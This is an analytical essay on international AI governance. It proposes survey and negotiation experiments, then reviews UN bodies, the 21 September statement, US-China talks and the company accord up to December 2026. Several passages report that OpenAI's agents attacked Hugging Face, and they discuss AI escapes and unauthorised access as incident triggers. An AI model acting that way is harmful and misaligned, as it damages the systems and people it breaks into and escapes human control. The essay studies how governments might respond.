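There seems to be no published experiment that compares an AI body with a minimal mandate to a confederal one. Researchers could run one with the methods already described. A conjoint survey might use these features:

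| Feature | Narrower option | Wider option |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Preventing catastrophe from the most capable AI | The same, plus joint development and sharing the benefits |
| Money | Contributions from governments | A levy on AI companies |
| Emergencies | Members vote before the body acts | Officials act at once, and their powers lapse after 30 days unless members renew them |
| Frontier development | Companies, under a compute cap | A jointly owned laboratory |

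The survey should mix these options at random instead of presenting two fixed packages. If people rejected a fixed confederal package, researchers could not tell whether they objected to its remit or its levy. The survey should also vary what membership would cost an average household and whether the rival power has joined, since an American may feel very differently about a treaty that China has refused. Half the respondents could read the best arguments against the body before answering. The most important samples would be in the United States and China, with others in countries such as India, Germany and Brazil that might join early or hold out.

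A survey would not show what negotiators would do, so researchers could also run simulated negotiations, giving half the groups a narrow draft treaty and the other half a broad one. The groups would otherwise start from the same position. The researchers would record whether the players signed, what they changed, who cheated, and whether the agreement survived a crisis. Former American and Chinese officials would make better players than students, and players should be free to reject whichever draft they receive.

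The difficulty is that this comparison needs many games. Even if researchers repeated all 43 games of Intelligence Rising and divided them between the two drafts, they could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as agreement in 30% of games with one draft and 70% with the other. To detect a difference between 40% and 60%, they would need about 190 games, or almost 900 hours of play at the pace of Intelligence Rising, and few former officials have that much time.

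## What states have done since 2023

The agreements governments make are better evidence than survey answers or moves in a game. Since 2023, governments have set up a UN panel, started an annual discussion and promised a hotline, but they have not created the agency that several prominent people called for that year.

### Calls for an agency, and what followed

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most capable AI. An international authority would inspect systems above some threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict how companies released them. They wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say, so this was an early proposal for a minimal mandate.

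The Elders, a group of former leaders, called for an international AI safety body the same month. In the group's statement, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who then chaired it, compared the moment with the start of the nuclear age in 1945. In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

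In September 2024, an advisory body appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It suggested that an institution with powers of verification and enforcement might become necessary later if the risks grew. That month, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promised the panel and the dialogue but no agency, and is not legally binding.

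In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, neither of which may deal with military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish a summary report each year, which may inform policy but may not prescribe it, and they have no right to enter a data centre or demand a company's records. The dialogue brings governments, companies and others together for two days a year and cannot adopt binding rules.

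The United States opposed even this panel, voting against the appointment of its members in February 2026. The General Assembly approved them 117 to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

The same governments have accepted binding rules when they could enforce the rules themselves. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024. The convention lets each member exempt national security and decide how to apply the rules to private companies.

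The panel presented its first assessment when UN members met in Geneva in July 2026. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, called the Geneva meetings a chance to begin building a global agency. A few days earlier, Altman had proposed a more limited "simple framework" with a forum led by the United States. Chesterman and Hall replied that AI was too important to leave to a few companies or a small number of powerful states.

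Later in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the panel warned on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack, that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The panel could comment only on what OpenAI and outside analysts had already published. A body with the power to investigate could have asked its own questions in July.

### The statement of 21 September

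That same day, governments came closest to asking for an authority. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories: leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland, and the president of the European Commission. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised it.

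The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with compulsory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

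The institution in the third request would have some of the functions of a minimal mandate. Its standards and verification might resemble the certification that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. It could convene governments in an emergency, but the statement does not mention any power to stop a training run. The signatories also set no deadline for exploring the idea.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland had not signed, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian article relaying Politico's reporting. Japan, South Korea and India are not on the list either. None of the five largest developers that Epoch AI names is based in a signatory country. An institution with only the signatories as members could inspect data centres on their territory, but it would have no authority over the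 laboratories that build frontier systems.

The signatories have some leverage, since they include the Netherlands, where the chip-machine maker ASML is based. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI companies immediately and bar from its market any that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Germany, Canada and Australia could start doing this without American consent, though the eight signatories that belong to the European Union would have to act through common rules in many areas. The statement contains no threat to exclude companies and, as DCNews notes, no request for a slowdown.

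Its organisers also differed on where the institution should sit. Stubb preferred something like the IAEA inside the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject it just for being a UN body. Støre looked to the G7 and to Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which he considered more focused than the UN. António Costa, who chairs meetings of EU leaders, asked for a "central role" for the UN in setting global standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026).

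A UN institution would need a Secretary-General to promote it, but on 1 December 2026 nobody had yet been designated to succeed Guterres and support or oppose the plan. His term ends on 31 December, and he has refused to stay on temporarily. A successor needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. In the ninth informal ballot, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica got ten votes, but two permanent members opposed her, according to Patrika's *UN को नहीं मिल रहा नया बॉस!*. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, came second. Enikos' *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Grynspan won the tenth ballot by 11 to 4, but that there was still no final decision.

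### The American refusal

The day after the statement appeared, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This rules out even a very narrow authority for now, because he objects to international control itself, whatever its scope.

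Executives of the companies he wants to protect took a different position when they briefed the Security Council on 23 September. Aguirre reports that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Common tests would help an inspectorate, but they would not oblige anyone to stop.

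### What the United States and China agreed on

Trump opposes global rules but has dealt with China directly. After their summit in Washington, he and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September that their governments would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

The United States and China used different names for their dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government's announcement of a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general. The texts otherwise match closely, and both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel.

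Before the summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures and notes that they include no verification or enforcement.

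A channel's usefulness also depends on the information that governments put into it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff for the job.

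Experts already disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the United States would have had to report it under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. The higher threshold would keep minor cases out of the channel, but China would not hear about an escape that happened to do little damage, even if the next one might do much more.

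#### What happened by December

In November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the American and Chinese governments were still establishing the channel and expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It is unclear whether they held the formal session due by the end of that month.

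Trump and Xi met again in China in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. This would extend a principle from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the new understanding, so the only evidence for it is Bessent's account. Nobody has defined how involved a human must be or what counts as a major action.

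Trump also said that both leaders wanted regulations for AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statements, though he might accept rules he negotiated with Xi while still refusing any from the UN. In the same week, his administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely and tightened its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. Governments are willing to control AI development when they can act alone and the target is a rival.

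### Proposals from experts and former leaders

Others asked for more that September. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called on the countries that develop AI or belong to its supply chain to agree on things that AI must never do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Ten days later, Robinson and Üzümcü argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed dangers such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now do the same for AI. In 2024, Robinson had already repeated the Elders' call for an AI safety body and complained that the promises countries made at that year's summit in Seoul were still voluntary (*Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*).

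Any member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, a power many designers of an AI authority would like it to have. No member used this power while Ahmet Üzümcü ran the organisation, from 2010 to 2018. Governments may accept a strong power in a treaty partly because they expect others to be reluctant to use it.

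The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises narrower proposals from two members of a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would also prohibit AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He proposed a military hotline, because automated systems might exchange attacks faster than people could work out what had happened.

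Jiang's most useful suggestion may be a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he warned, each country could use the same words to justify a different amount of autonomy. The understanding that Bessent described two months later has this weakness.

Experience with an older hotline suggests the new channel may fail in a crisis. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, notes that Chinese officials would not answer American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days or longer. An agreement could reduce this delay by letting technical staff on both sides send a first warning without political approval.

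Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' proposals. The proposals are much narrower than the drafted AI treaties, since they would restrict a few uses of AI and leave both countries free to train any AI system.

### Promises from American companies

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

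The accord covers almost every American company that an authority over frontier AI would need to deal with, including the designer of most of the chips. Outside auditors could develop methods that international inspectors might later use. But the accord gives other governments no role, and a company could abandon it without breaking any law. Because it is voluntary, it also cannot supply the compulsory incident reports that Triolo thinks the channel with China needs.

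### Whether thin cooperation grows

None of these steps gives an international body any of the three contested powers, though a few come close on crisis response or control of development.

| Step | Taxation | Crisis response | Control of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | None | None | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | None | Public warnings | None |
| Statement of 21 September | None | A future body might convene states | A future body might set standards and enable verification |
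| US-China dialogue and channel | None | Warnings, once the channel works | None; possible exchange of testing methods |
| Trump and Xi on military AI | None | None | None; limits military use |
| White House accord | None | None | Companies control themselves, with outside auditors |
| American and Chinese experts' proposals | None | A military hotline | None; limits on some uses |
| Robinson and Üzümcü | Not specified | Not specified | International governance, on the example of earlier global risks |

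This may be about as much as states will accept. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said that the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the United States and China allow. He argued that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts the same difficulty for closely matched rivals.

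Arms control more broadly is also going badly. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that year ended without agreement. Governments that can't renew controls they have accepted for decades seem unlikely to agree on stricter ones for AI.

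Concern about AI has already produced modest progress on nuclear risk outside the usual treaties, and Perry World House thinks further agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than agreements on either alone. Greminger (2026), who directs a security policy centre in Geneva, similarly argues that rivals may need only a shared view of the threat to cooperate. The report he was introducing recommends common definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and a collective response. Governments could adopt this light framework without settling their other disputes.

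The ozone treaties are the best evidence that a limited agreement can become a strong one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly asked countries to cooperate on research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 1990 members agreed to phase those chemicals out and created a fund to help poorer countries. The protocol lets a large majority tighten existing limits for everyone, although members have so far always reached consensus.

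Like ozone-depleting chemicals, AI has few large producers. But companies could replace the chemicals with something almost as profitable, while a company or country that gives up frontier AI has no equivalent substitute. Scientists could also measure the hole in the ozone layer. Governments have no evidence that clear for AI, although the incidents of 2026 have made the danger easier to believe in.

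Cooperation that begins after an accident can also stay limited, as the rules for reporting nuclear accidents did after Chernobyl. The incident channel came quickly too, eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but its speed is little indication of whether it will grow.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the closest parallel. The two governments agreed on it in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months. Limits on missiles followed in 1972, and serious inspections on each other's territory in 1987. This supports the hopeful reading, but the inspections came 24 years after the hotline. At the rate algorithms are improving, any cap on training would be useless long before anyone could check it if inspections took that long again.

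Those agreements also never created a common authority. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, but each kept control of its own decisions. If the present channel develops the same way, it would probably lead to bilateral limits with mutual inspection, closer to Plan A than to an IAEA for AI. The 20 countries that signed the September statement would then have to follow rules they had little part in writing.

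The thin reading therefore seems right about taxation and joint development, since no government has proposed either. It is less clearly right about warning and inspection, since the United States and China have at least said they want to exchange information. Three steps would be good evidence that this cooperation is growing: compulsory incident reports in both countries, a written threshold for passing them on, and American and Chinese engineers testing a model together.
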